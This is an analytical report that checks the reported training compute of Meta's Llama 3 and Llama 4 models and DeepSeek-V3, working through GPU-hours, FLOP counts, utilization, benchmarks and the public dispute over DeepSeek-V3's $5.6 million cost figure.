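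In December 2024 Meta published Llama 3.3 70B, a newly tuned model that scored 77 on a mathematics test where the Llama 3.1 version had scored 68. Meta's *llama-3.3-70b-instruct* gives 7.0 million hours, the same figure as for Llama 3.1 70B. This hints that Meta doesn't count post-training, though the new work may have been too small to change the rounded figure. The page also repeats the 39.3 million total for the whole Llama 3.1 family, so Meta may have copied the old text.

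*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that Meta used the 405B to improve the smaller models during post-training, and that the fine-tuning data for the family included more than 25 million synthetic examples. Meta doesn't say which model's reported GPU-hours, if any, include the time spent generating them. That time can't explain the low MFU implied by the April figures, because those hours cover only pretraining.

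### Repeated runs

The hours might also include training that contributed nothing to the released weights. To judge the value of a small dataset, Meta continued training a half-trained copy of the 8B on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from that dataset. Each such test takes about 1.9e21 FLOP, or 1,600 GPU-hours at the 405B's average rate, so more than 500 tests would be needed to account for the 870,000 hours.

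A simpler possible explanation is an abandoned full-length run, which would account for 590,000 hours at the 405B's rate. Meta hasn't published how many tests and restarts it ran or whether its GPU-hours include them, so outsiders can't put a useful limit on how much of the gap this could explain.

### What H100s achieve on the same models

The remaining possible explanation is low efficiency. Meta published throughput figures only for the 405B, but NVIDIA has benchmarked both the 8B and the 405B on H100s. In BF16, NVIDIA reached an MFU of 58–60% with the 8B on 8 to 128 GPUs and 54–55% with the 405B on 576 to 2,304 GPUs. These percentages count attention between all pairs of tokens. In 6ND terms, MFU on the largest cluster used for each model was about 49% for the 8B and 50% for the 405B.

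So an 8-billion-parameter model can use an H100 efficiently. At NVIDIA's rate on 128 GPUs, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 418,000 GPU-hours, and Meta's published figure is 3.5 times that. The same calculation for the 405B gives 21.4 million GPU-hours, and Meta's figure is 1.4 times that.

However, NVIDIA's conditions were easier. Its benchmark lasts only 50 steps and uses the time of the last one, so it leaves out crashes and restarts. More importantly, NVIDIA increased the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs, which kept the batch at about 131,000 tokens per GPU per step.

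A developer that wants to finish training quickly can't give each GPU 131,000 tokens per step, as NVIDIA did. Meta would have needed about 2,000 GPUs to use 1.46 million GPU-hours in a month. At 131,000 tokens per GPU, the batch would have been 266 million tokens, compared with the 16 million Meta used for most of the 405B's training. With a 16-million-token batch, each GPU would get about 8,000 tokens per step, a sixteenth of NVIDIA's amount, but would still have to exchange updates for the whole model with the others after every step. The GPUs would therefore spend much more of their time communicating.

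This is a guess about Meta's setup, since Meta hasn't published the number of GPUs or the batch size for the 8B. The Llama 3.2 figures fit it fairly well. The 3B has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B but used only 24% more GPU-hours, as one would expect if much of the time went on overheads that don't shrink with the model. However, Meta gives only an upper limit for the tokens, so the two models may not have had equal amounts of data. The network is a less likely cause, because Meta reports that it tuned the smaller models' InfiniBand and the 405B's Ethernet to perform equally well.

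Low efficiency probably accounts for the largest part of the gap, because it would explain why implied MFU rises steadily with model size. One abandoned 8B run wouldn't make the 1B and 3B models look inefficient too. But without a throughput figure for any of the small models, we can't divide the 870,000 hours between slow training and discarded training.

NVIDIA's FP8 results help interpret Llama 4's figures. MFU was lower in FP8, at 39–41% for the 8B and 43–44% for the 405B, but training was faster. On the largest clusters, the chips processed 35% more tokens per second with the 8B and 58% more with the 405B. MFU fell because its denominator, the chips' peak speed, is twice as high in FP8.

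### Llama 4 Scout and Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released its first mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token. The GPU-hours and token counts below come from Meta's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, the Llama 4 model card hosted by NVIDIA, and the other figures are calculated from them.

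| | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion |
| H100-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million |
| 6ND | 4.1e24 FLOP | 2.2e24 FLOP |
| Average rate per GPU | 227 TFLOP/s | 262 TFLOP/s |
| Implied MFU against the BF16 peak | 23% | 26% |
| Implied MFU against the FP8 peak | 11% | 13% |

The correct percentage depends on the number format used in training, which also complicates DeepSeek-V3's figures. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of the models, presents FP8 as part of Meta's approach to efficient training but gives an FP8 throughput only for a third model, Behemoth. Meta distributes Scout's weights in BF16 and Maverick's in both formats, but this doesn't establish which format it used for training. Comparing rates in TFLOP/s is safer because they don't depend on which format's peak throughput is used. Scout and Maverick both had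 lower rates than the 405B's average of 342 TFLOP/s.

Scout also used 16% more GPU-hours per token than Maverick, despite having the same number of active parameters. Meta pretrained Scout on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, so attention may account for some of the difference.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta no credit for disclosing Llama 4's training compute, because Meta reported hours instead of FLOP. That is strict, since anyone can calculate the FLOP from the active parameters and the tokens. The report also marked Meta down for not saying how many GPUs it used or how many days the run took. Those omissions matter more for checking the hours, as does the lack of a throughput figure for either model.

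### Behemoth, the uncounted teacher

Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Meta used it for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. Meta says distillation from Behemoth substantially improved Maverick's quality.

The published 7.38 million hours are exactly the sum of Scout's and Maverick's, with no row for Behemoth. Its own hours are easy to estimate, because Meta reported 390 TFLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs and a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens:

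6 × 288e9 × 30e12 ≈ 5.2e25 FLOP

At 390 TFLOP/s, that takes about 37 million GPU-hours, five times the published total of 7.38 million for Llama 4. That total can't include the full run, because H100s running continuously at their FP8 peak could do only 5.3e25 FLOP in that many hours, and the three models together need 5.8e25.

A forum discussion, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, also puts Behemoth at 5e25 FLOP, with a utilization of 20%. Both calculations start from Meta's announcement, so their agreement confirms only the arithmetic. Behemoth was still training at the time of the announcement, so the 37 million GPU-hours is an estimate for training on the full 30 trillion tokens.

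Behemoth, the teacher, has to run a forward pass over the text to produce targets for Maverick, the student. This takes 2 × 288 billion FLOP per token, while training Maverick on the same token takes 6 × 17 billion. The forward pass therefore uses 5.6 times as much compute as Maverick's training, not counting the compute used to train Behemoth itself.

Meta avoided most of this compute by distilling while training Behemoth, which required those forward passes anyway. But Maverick also trained on some data that Behemoth had not processed, and Meta ran extra forward passes for that data. If it made up a tenth of Maverick's tokens, the extra passes would have taken about 900,000 GPU-hours at 390 TFLOP/s, more than a third of the 2.38 million published for Maverick. Meta hasn't disclosed the actual share, or whether the published figure includes any of this work.

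Meta had been more open about this seven months earlier, when it released Llama 3.2. The 1B and 3B models learned partly from the outputs of the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Meta listed the 86,000 GPU-hours spent generating those outputs in a separate column and included them in the Llama 3.2 total of 916,000. It is still unclear what the 86,000 hours cover, because running the 70B over all 9 trillion training tokens would take about four times as much compute as 86,000 H100-hours can supply at the BF16 peak. Meta presumably used the 70B's outputs for only part of the data, or counted some of the work elsewhere.

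Meta abandoned Llama 4 Behemoth before release because of poor performance, according to *llama 4*, a page of notes on the models. Going by the model cards alone, Meta's training compute fell from 39.3 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 to 7.38 million for Llama 4. A full Behemoth run would bring the Llama 4 total to about 44 million.

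## DeepSeek-V3: checking the 2.788 million GPU-hours

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 for anyone to download. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million GPU-hours for its full training, about an eleventh of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek gave the number of tokens but no FLOP total or utilization. In May 2025 its engineers published the training speed in a separate paper, which allows a much closer check.

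### Where the hours went

| Stage | H800-hours | Equivalent days on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

NVIDIA made the H800 to comply with US export rules. Its links between chips in the same server carry 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The 2.788 million GPU-hours exclude earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million cost by multiplying those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

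Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 4,096. Context extension then trained the model to handle longer text, using 1,000 steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens and 1,000 more on sequences of 128,000. DeepSeek cut the number of sequences per step as they got longer, so each step still processed about 63 million tokens, the same as a normal pre-training step. The 2,000 steps processed 126 billion tokens in total. At the pre-training speed, they would have taken about 23,000 GPU-hours, but DeepSeek reports five times that.

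The difference comes from attention, which the 6ND rule ignores. The rule gives an average of only 65 TFLOP/s per GPU for context extension, under 7% of the BF16 peak. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, attention takes several times more arithmetic than the rest of the model. Counting it brings the two context-extension phases to about 1.05e23 FLOP and the average rate to 245 TFLOP/s, or 25% of peak, which is ordinary for training on long text. Context extension adds about 3% to the model's training compute.

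In post-training, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model partly on outputs from its reasoning model R1. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to less than two and a half hours on the whole cluster. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the total would rise by less than 2%. The check therefore depends almost entirely on the 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pre-training.

### The training speed

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compared two ways of wiring the cluster's network. They trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with each design and got almost identical speeds, 272.80 and 272.52 billion tokens per day. At the higher speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days, and

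54.25 days × 24 × 2,048 GPUs ≈ 2.667 million GPU-hours

This is within about 0.1% of the published 2.664 million GPU-hours. Both figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The comparison is still a better test than multiplying parameters by tokens, because the speed comes with details that must be consistent with each other.

The figures are consistent. Zhao and colleagues report that each step took 19.926 seconds, and the parts they break it into add up to 19.90 seconds. After an initial build-up, each step used 15,360 sequences, or 62.9 million tokens at full length. At 19.926 seconds per step, training could complete 4,336 of these steps a day, or 272.8 billion tokens.

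That last calculation also shows that the daily speed is extrapolated from the time for one step to a full 24 hours, with no allowance for crashes, restarts or maintenance. The hours the cluster actually spent on the run should be higher than the daily speed implies.

### A total that looks multiplied

DeepSeek also says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying by 14.8 gives 2,664,000 exactly.

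DeepSeek probably calculated the pre-training total by multiplying a rounded, steady speed by the number of tokens. The total works out to exactly 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and the speed from the later paper works out to 180,200, which would naturally round to 180,000. If someone had instead read the total from a cluster log and rounded it to the nearest thousand, it would have had about a one-in-fifteen chance of matching a whole number of thousands per trillion tokens, so a coincidence is still possible.

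The residual supports the same conclusion. At the throughput DeepSeek reports, training on the declared tokens takes all of the published hours, which leaves a residual of approximately zero. The same calculation left 14% of the hours unexplained for Llama 3.1 405B and 29% for Beam. If DeepSeek's hours came from a cluster log, a residual of zero would be more surprising than either of those.

If hours are missing, some would come from the build-up period, when DeepSeek raised the batch size from 3,072 sequences to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens. Small batches are less efficient. In a full-size step, the GPUs spent 2.06 seconds waiting for work to pass between groups of layers and 0.29 seconds updating the parameters. If those times stayed the same for small batches and the batch size grew evenly, the build-up took about 10,000 extra GPU-hours.

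Hardware failures probably used more GPU-hours than the build-up. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, DeepSeek's smaller cluster would have had about 52 during pre-training. These would have used about 30,000 GPU-hours at 17 minutes each, the upper limit for Meta's average, or 84,000 at Beam's 47 minutes. Adding the build-up gives a plausible omission of 40,000 to 94,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5–3.5% of the published figure.

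DeepSeek says it had no "irrecoverable loss spikes" and performed no rollbacks, which would rule out one large source of lost GPU-hours. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's error. Developers sometimes respond by returning to an earlier checkpoint and training again from there, which can lose days of work. But a GPU failure also forces a restart from a checkpoint, and in context the statement seems to be about the stability of the learning process, so it may not rule out those restarts. Zhao and colleagues themselves list node crashes, GPU failures and dropped network connections as problems for long training jobs, although they give no count for this run.

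DeepSeek also says that pre-training took less than two months. If it measured this from the start and end dates, pre-training lasted at most about 60 days, and the published GPU-hours would be at most about 11% too low. But DeepSeek presents the duration as a consequence of the speed per trillion tokens, so it may come from the same multiplication as the GPU-hours.

None of this suggests that DeepSeek hid anything. Multiplying a steady rate of GPU-hours per token by the token count is a reasonable way to describe what a run requires. An inspector should expect the total in a cluster log to be a few per cent higher than this figure.

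### Four ways to get the FLOP

The missing FLOP total can be calculated in several ways.

| Calculation for pre-training | FLOP | Average rate per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.29e24 | 343 TFLOP/s | 35% | 17% |
| 250 billion FLOP per token × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.70e24 | 386 TFLOP/s | 39% | 19% |
| 385 TFLOP/s × 2.664 million hours | 3.69e24 | 385 TFLOP/s | 39% | 19% |
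| 432 TFLOP/s × 2.664 million hours | 4.14e24 | 432 TFLOP/s | 44% | 22% |

The top row uses the 6ND rule. The public weights let outsiders check its parameter count but not its token count. Edward Yang counted 36,625,618,432 active parameters in *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture* (2026), leaving out the input embedding and including the full output layer. Using his figure instead of 37 billion lowers the result by 1%, to 3.25e24 FLOP.

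The difference in training compute explains why DeepSeek-V3 needed so many fewer GPU-hours than Llama 3.1 405B, which is the most obvious reason to doubt DeepSeek's figure. By the 6ND rule, the Llama model took 11.6 times as much compute as V3's pre-training, and it also took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours. The average rates per GPU are nearly the same, 342 TFLOP/s for Meta and 343 for DeepSeek, so the difference in hours comes from the number of active parameters. The rates match partly by luck, since DeepSeek used a faster number format on chips with slower connections, and Meta's hours probably include downtime.

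The figure of 250 billion FLOP per token comes from Zhao and colleagues. It is higher than the 222 billion from the 6ND rule because it includes attention. V3's published dimensions give nearly the same total. Its parameters need 220 billion FLOP per token, using Yang's count, and attention over 4,096 tokens adds another 31 billion, or 14%, which is a lot for such short sequences. The usual formula for dense models would give about 5%, but V3's attention is much wider than the rest of the model.

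The two rows based on measured rates are not independent confirmation. DeepSeek's speed works out to 1,542 tokens per second on each GPU, and 385 TFLOP/s is that speed multiplied by 250 billion FLOP per token, not a reading from a hardware counter. Multiplying the rate by the hours recovers the same 250 billion FLOP for every token, so the second and third rows have to agree as long as the hours and the speed are consistent.

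Even 250 billion FLOP per token is probably a little low, because DeepSeek's figure seems to leave out an extra module that V3 had during training. The module predicted one token further ahead, which improves the model, and it can be removed after training. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, a page of benchmark results, includes V3 with and without the module. Dividing the FLOP rate by the token rate gives about 260 billion FLOP per token with it and 250 billion without. At 260 billion, pre-training took 3.85e24 FLOP.

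### Two ways to count attention

The 385 and 432 TFLOP/s figures differ only in how floating-point operations are counted. Both describe the same chips doing the same steps in 19.926 seconds.

A mask stops the model from comparing each token with later ones, which rules out nearly half of the possible comparisons. A causal count leaves these out, while a non-causal count includes them as though the model had made them.

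For V3, attention takes 31 billion FLOP per token by the causal count and 61 billion by the non-causal count. Using the non-causal count raises the total from 250 billion to about 280 billion FLOP per token, which at 1,542 tokens per second is 432 TFLOP/s.

Zhao and colleagues associate the causal count with FlashAttention, widely used software that skips the masked comparisons, and the non-causal count with Megatron, NVIDIA's training software. The causal count is closer to the computation the chips performed, so it is the better one to compare with a hardware record. Such a record should be slightly higher still, because DeepSeek saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results. I estimate from the model's dimensions that this extra work was about 3% of the total.

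DeepSeek's count also avoids the uncertainty that document masking caused for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek packed several documents into each training sequence but didn't mask them from each other. The attention compute therefore depends only on the sequence length and the model's dimensions, both of which are public.

### Which peak to divide by

DeepSeek reports an MFU of 38.9% on the causal count and 43.7% on the non-causal one. Both figures use the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, but V3 was trained largely in FP8, which has a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Against the FP8 peak, the causal MFU is 19%.

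DeepSeek used a mix of number formats, so neither denominator is quite right. It ran the main matrix multiplications in FP8 in both the forward and backward passes, and kept attention, the output layer and the component that chooses experts in BF16 or a more precise format. Going by the model's dimensions, about 85% of the FLOP were in FP8. A chip running each part at its format's peak speed would average about 1,720 TFLOP/s, and 385 TFLOP/s is 22% of that.

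The 22% figure is low partly because V3's experts are spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens constantly have to travel between machines. DeepSeek says that this communication would have taken about as long as computation if its software hadn't done both at once. Handling the traffic occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. FP8 numbers also need frequent rescaling to stay accurate, which takes time but isn't included in the FLOP count.

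As with Llama 4, the rate in TFLOP/s is the safer figure to quote, provided that the method of counting attention comes with it.

### Why outside estimates differ

An outsider who starts from V3's hours has to choose a peak and a utilization. Reasonable-looking choices lead to very different totals.

| Assumed peak | Assumed utilization | FLOP from 2.664 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 756 TFLOP/s (BF16, plug-in card) | 40% | 2.9e24 |
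| 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | 30% | 2.8e24 |
| 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | 50% | 4.7e24 |
| 1,979 TFLOP/s (FP8) | 20% | 3.8e24 |
| 1,979 TFLOP/s (FP8) | 30% | 5.7e24 |

The top row uses the peak for the plug-in version of NVIDIA's H800, but DeepSeek used the server version, which is faster. The bottom row uses a peak that suits most of the arithmetic, but its utilization, though normal for BF16, is much too high for this run.

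Working from the model's dimensions leaves less room for error. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* calculated an MFU of about 37% from public data, between the 35% that the 6ND rule gives and DeepSeek's own 39%. Because it relied on DeepSeek's figures for the run, it checks the arithmetic but not the reported GPU-hours.

### A match that depends on errors cancelling

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) estimates that V3's training took about 2.5 million GPU-hours and calls the match with DeepSeek's 2.8 million "remarkably good", but the inputs don't support that conclusion. Press got the estimate by converting 2.9e24 FLOP, the result of his general formula for training compute, into GPU-hours.

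One problem is that Press assumed most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek used 4,096 tokens for all of pre-training and 32,000 for only 1,000 steps afterwards. With the correct length, his formula gives 1.8e24 FLOP.

Another is the unit, because Press counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. Converting to the usual unit, which counts them as two, doubles the result to 3.7e24 FLOP, almost exactly what DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token implies. The close match is partly luck, because the formula describes a dense model that happens to have about as many parameters as V3 has active ones.

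Correcting the FLOP spoils the match in hours. Press assumed that each GPU does 300 TFLOP/s, well below DeepSeek's 385. At that speed, 3.7e24 FLOP would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, about a fifth more than DeepSeek's total. His original answer came close because a FLOP count that was too low met a speed that was also too low. (Dividing 2.9e24 FLOP by 300 TFLOP/s gives 2.7 million hours, not 2.5 million. The difference seems to come from a rounded cost per FLOP.)

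### Can the chips go that fast?

NVIDIA has come close to DeepSeek's training speed on the same model. Its *Performance Summary* reports 1,297 tokens per second per GPU for V3 on 1,024 H100s, using software release 25.09. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's training software, reports a higher speed of 1,412.

| Test | Chips | Tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
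|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s | 1,542 | 2.67 million |
| NVIDIA, release 25.09 | 1,024 H100s | 1,297 | 3.17 million |
| NVIDIA, 2026 paper | 1,024 H100s | 1,412 | 2.91 million |

DeepSeek's speed is still 9% higher than the better of NVIDIA's results, even though NVIDIA had the easier task. NVIDIA used half as many GPUs, with faster links inside each server. It also forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, whereas in real training some experts get more tokens than others, and the GPUs with fewer tokens have to wait for the rest.

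Comparing FLOP rates would understate the gap. NVIDIA's 368 TFLOP/s is 4% lower than DeepSeek's 385, but NVIDIA's figure includes the module that predicts an additional token and DeepSeek's does not. Including it would raise DeepSeek's rate to about 400.

The 9% is weak evidence that DeepSeek exaggerated. DeepSeek designed the model and its training software together for this cluster, and it limited each token to experts in at most four servers to reduce traffic. NVIDIA describes its settings as the best it found by experiment, not the best possible. Software also improves quickly. Patel and Nishball (2025) found in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that BF16 throughput for a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s rose by 57% during 2024.

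DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are well above the minimum the hardware would allow. Yang's series *DeepSeek-V3* sets out to build a roofline model of V3's training, which calculates the fastest speed the hardware could allow. In a crude version based on the figures above, pre-training would take about 600,000 GPU-hours if every operation ran at the peak speed for its format and the GPUs never sat idle, and DeepSeek reports 4.5 times that.

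A newer benchmark is of limited use for checking DeepSeek's figure. MLPerf, an industry competition for training speed, added V3 pre-training in version 6.0, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, completed the test in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, or just 276 GPU-hours. But MLPerf tests stop when the model reaches a set target, long before 14.8 trillion tokens, and these chips are much faster than H800s. In NVIDIA's own tests, the same generation of chip reached 6,288 tokens per second on V3, four times DeepSeek's speed.

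All this evidence makes it unlikely that DeepSeek did much more training in the published hours than it reported, but it doesn't rule out a run that took more hours. Training V3 on 30 trillion tokens in the published hours would have required each GPU to process more than twice as many tokens per second as NVIDIA has managed on H100s. If the run had taken 5 million GPU-hours, the required speed would have been about 820 tokens per second per GPU, which is easier to reach than the speed DeepSeek reported, so only a record from the cluster itself, not a benchmark, could rule out the longer run.

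## The dispute over DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek calculated its cost figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by $2, its assumed price for renting one H800 for an hour. Pre-training comes to $5.328 million, context extension to $238,000 and post-training to $10,000, for a total of $5.576 million. Because DeepSeek assumed a price instead of using invoices or electricity bills, the dollar figure adds no information about the run beyond the GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, the total would be $8.4 million.

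The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the $5.6 million covers only the model's official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what that part contributes.

The clause leaves some borderline cases open. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model in its R1 series. If training that model cost anything like the $294,000 that DeepSeek later published for R1, the 5,000 hours of post-training are too few to include it.

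### From GPU-hours to a headline

The first comparisons used GPU-hours. In December 2024 Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, compared V3's 2,788,000 hours with the 30,840,000 that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many. He concluded that a model at the 2024 frontier could now be trained for less than $6 million. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought V3 looked like the stronger model despite using about one-eleventh of the compute.

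The ratio is right, but Willison made it look stranger than it is by calling Llama the smaller model, which is true only of total parameters. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and Llama uses all 405 billion, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price, Llama's hours would cost $61.7 million, so the like-for-like ratio in dollars is also 11 to 1. Many later comparisons instead set V3's $5.6 million against American companies' total spending, which is in the billions.

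On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later, McKenna (2025) reported in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3–5% of what OpenAI's o1 had reportedly cost. That figure was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month before R1 came out. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in reaction to the releases.

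McKenna's article also quoted several sceptics. One doubted that DeepSeek could have built the model with the chips it described. Another accepted the figure but pointed out how much it excluded, and a third said DeepSeek had far more chips than it could admit to. Each objection could be true or false regardless of the others, but in the following weeks people often treated them as one.

### Is the figure false?

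Few people said outright that the GPU-hours were wrong, though Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, came close. He doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s and told McKenna that he didn't put much trust in what Chinese companies said, but he didn't give a different figure for the hours. In June, Reuters (2025) described growing scepticism in Washington, where some suspected that DeepSeek's capabilities were exaggerated and relied heavily on American technology.

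People usually doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good to have cost so little. In an article on R1, Epoch AI called misreporting implausible. It used the 6ND rule to estimate that pre-training took about 3e24 FLOP. Doing that much computation in 55 days on 2,048 H800s implies an MFU of about 23%. Epoch called this unspectacular and considered the reported hours "if anything high" for such a model.

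Epoch used the peak FP8 speed of the plug-in H800. Using the server version's peak lowers the utilization figure to 17%. This supports Epoch's case, because the chips would have had even more time to spare for the published training compute.

Epoch attributed the slowness of the run to communication between chips. In each of 58 layers, V3 sends every token to eight experts, most of them on other GPUs. Each transfer contains 7,168 numbers of 16 bits each, so 14.8 trillion tokens require about 1e20 bytes. If all of it had to cross the network between servers at 50 GB per second per GPU, sending tokens to the experts in the forward pass alone would take more than 11 days. Collecting the results and running the backward pass would multiply this several times, so communication alone could take longer than the whole run did. DeepSeek avoided that by overlapping communication with computation and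 by keeping much of the traffic inside servers. Epoch took the 23% utilization that DeepSeek achieved with these measures as a sign of how hard MoE models are to train efficiently.

The argument is weaker on performance. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much training compute as V3 but scores well below it. Epoch attributes this gap to V3's better architecture and possibly better data, but someone who suspected hidden training could cite the same gap as evidence of it.

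Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the gap was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 lagged the leading American models by the equivalent of roughly a factor of two in training cost, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost a bit under a fifth as much, a smaller drop than the trend predicts. Amodei runs a competitor and had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but he accepted the $6 million figure.

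He also wrote that outsiders can verify the model's size from the weights, but not the number of training tokens. Epoch's calculation takes the 14.8 trillion tokens as given. It shows that the declared training fits easily into the declared hours, but it would not detect if DeepSeek had understated tokens and hours in the same proportion.

A second source for the hours seemed to appear in January 2026. John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had obtained documents from Nvidia about its work with DeepSeek. According to Nvidia records cited in the committee's letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The letter attributes the savings to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek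 achieve.

Both phrases appear word for word in DeepSeek's technical report, published 13 months earlier. Nvidia's staff were almost certainly quoting it, so the letter doesn't contain an independent count of the hours. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) made this harder to notice by presenting the co-design phrase as Nvidia's own and applying it to R1. If Nvidia's engineers did help tune the training software, they may have seen how fast it ran, but the letter includes no measurement of speed.

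So the evidence that the figure is false remains thin, and the evidence that it is true still comes mostly from DeepSeek.

### Does it cover only the final run?

The figure does exclude some costs, as DeepSeek had already said. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, quoted the exclusion clause on the day of McKenna's article. He argued that a $6 million run could produce a model like R1 only if the lab had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger clusters. Two weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the cost claims "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". In an interview covered by Sun and Mackenzie (2025) in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, he said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round.

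The research firm SemiAnalysis published the most detailed version of this objection in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). *DeepSeek Debates* calls the $6 million headline "wrong" because the figure covers only part of the cost, and compares it to treating the price of one item on a product's list of parts as the cost of the whole product. It doesn't dispute the GPU-hours.

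DeepSeek is partly responsible for the confusion. The abstract of its report gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning that this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments. But the introduction, several pages later, states the exclusion right after the dollar figure, so anyone who took the figure from there could have seen it.

The amount the figure leaves out is harder to establish. In an early estimate, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, wrote that pre-training experiments had probably used two to four times the reported compute. That would be 5.6–11.2 million GPU-hours, or $11–22 million at DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour.

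Lambert based this on how labs usually work. They test ideas on many small models, typically with 1–7 billion parameters, so that they spend little time on big runs that fail. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for one release, Tülu 3, and only one of those runs would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. This is an informed guess made without data from DeepSeek, but it is consistent with what is known about development compute at other developers, such as OLMo's, who have counted theirs.

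Lambert's better-known figure is much larger: he estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, including salaries for a large technical team (the V3 paper lists 139 authors). That annual budget also pays for other models and for research that may never lead to one. Lambert called it deceptive to price a model by the cost of renting GPUs for its final training run. He later added a note that DeepSeek itself had said its figure left out other costs, and that his complaint was mainly about the public reaction.

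SemiAnalysis's totals are larger still, at about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them. They cover a whole fleet over years, while the $5.6 million covers two months' rent on a small part of one. The German technology site heise reports in *DeepSeek* that the servers hold 60,000 GPUs. If those ran for four years and the operating cost covers the same period, the total is $1.21 per available GPU-hour. If the GPUs were in use 60% of the time, each hour of use would cost about $2. SemiAnalysis's estimates therefore give no reason to think that DeepSeek chose an artificially low price.

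### Does DeepSeek have far more chips than it says?

DeepSeek's report describes the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3, not all of the company's chips. But McKenna reported that DeepSeek claimed access only to H800s and older A100s, and evidence of access to other chips could contradict that claim.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television in January 2025 that his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because US export controls prohibit their sale to China. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, but neither man gave evidence.

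Patel and colleagues corrected the type of chip. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the others were H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China, and some of these were still on order. heise lists 30,000 H20s and adds 10,000 older A100s, for a total of 60,000. It suggests that Wang may have heard "50,000 Hopper" and taken it to mean H100s. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in a footnote.

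The mistake matters because an H20's peak in BF16 is about 148 TFLOP/s, 15% of an H800's, so 50,000 Hopper GPUs in that mix could do about as much arithmetic as 24,500 H800s. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek also shared the GPUs with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving users as well as training.

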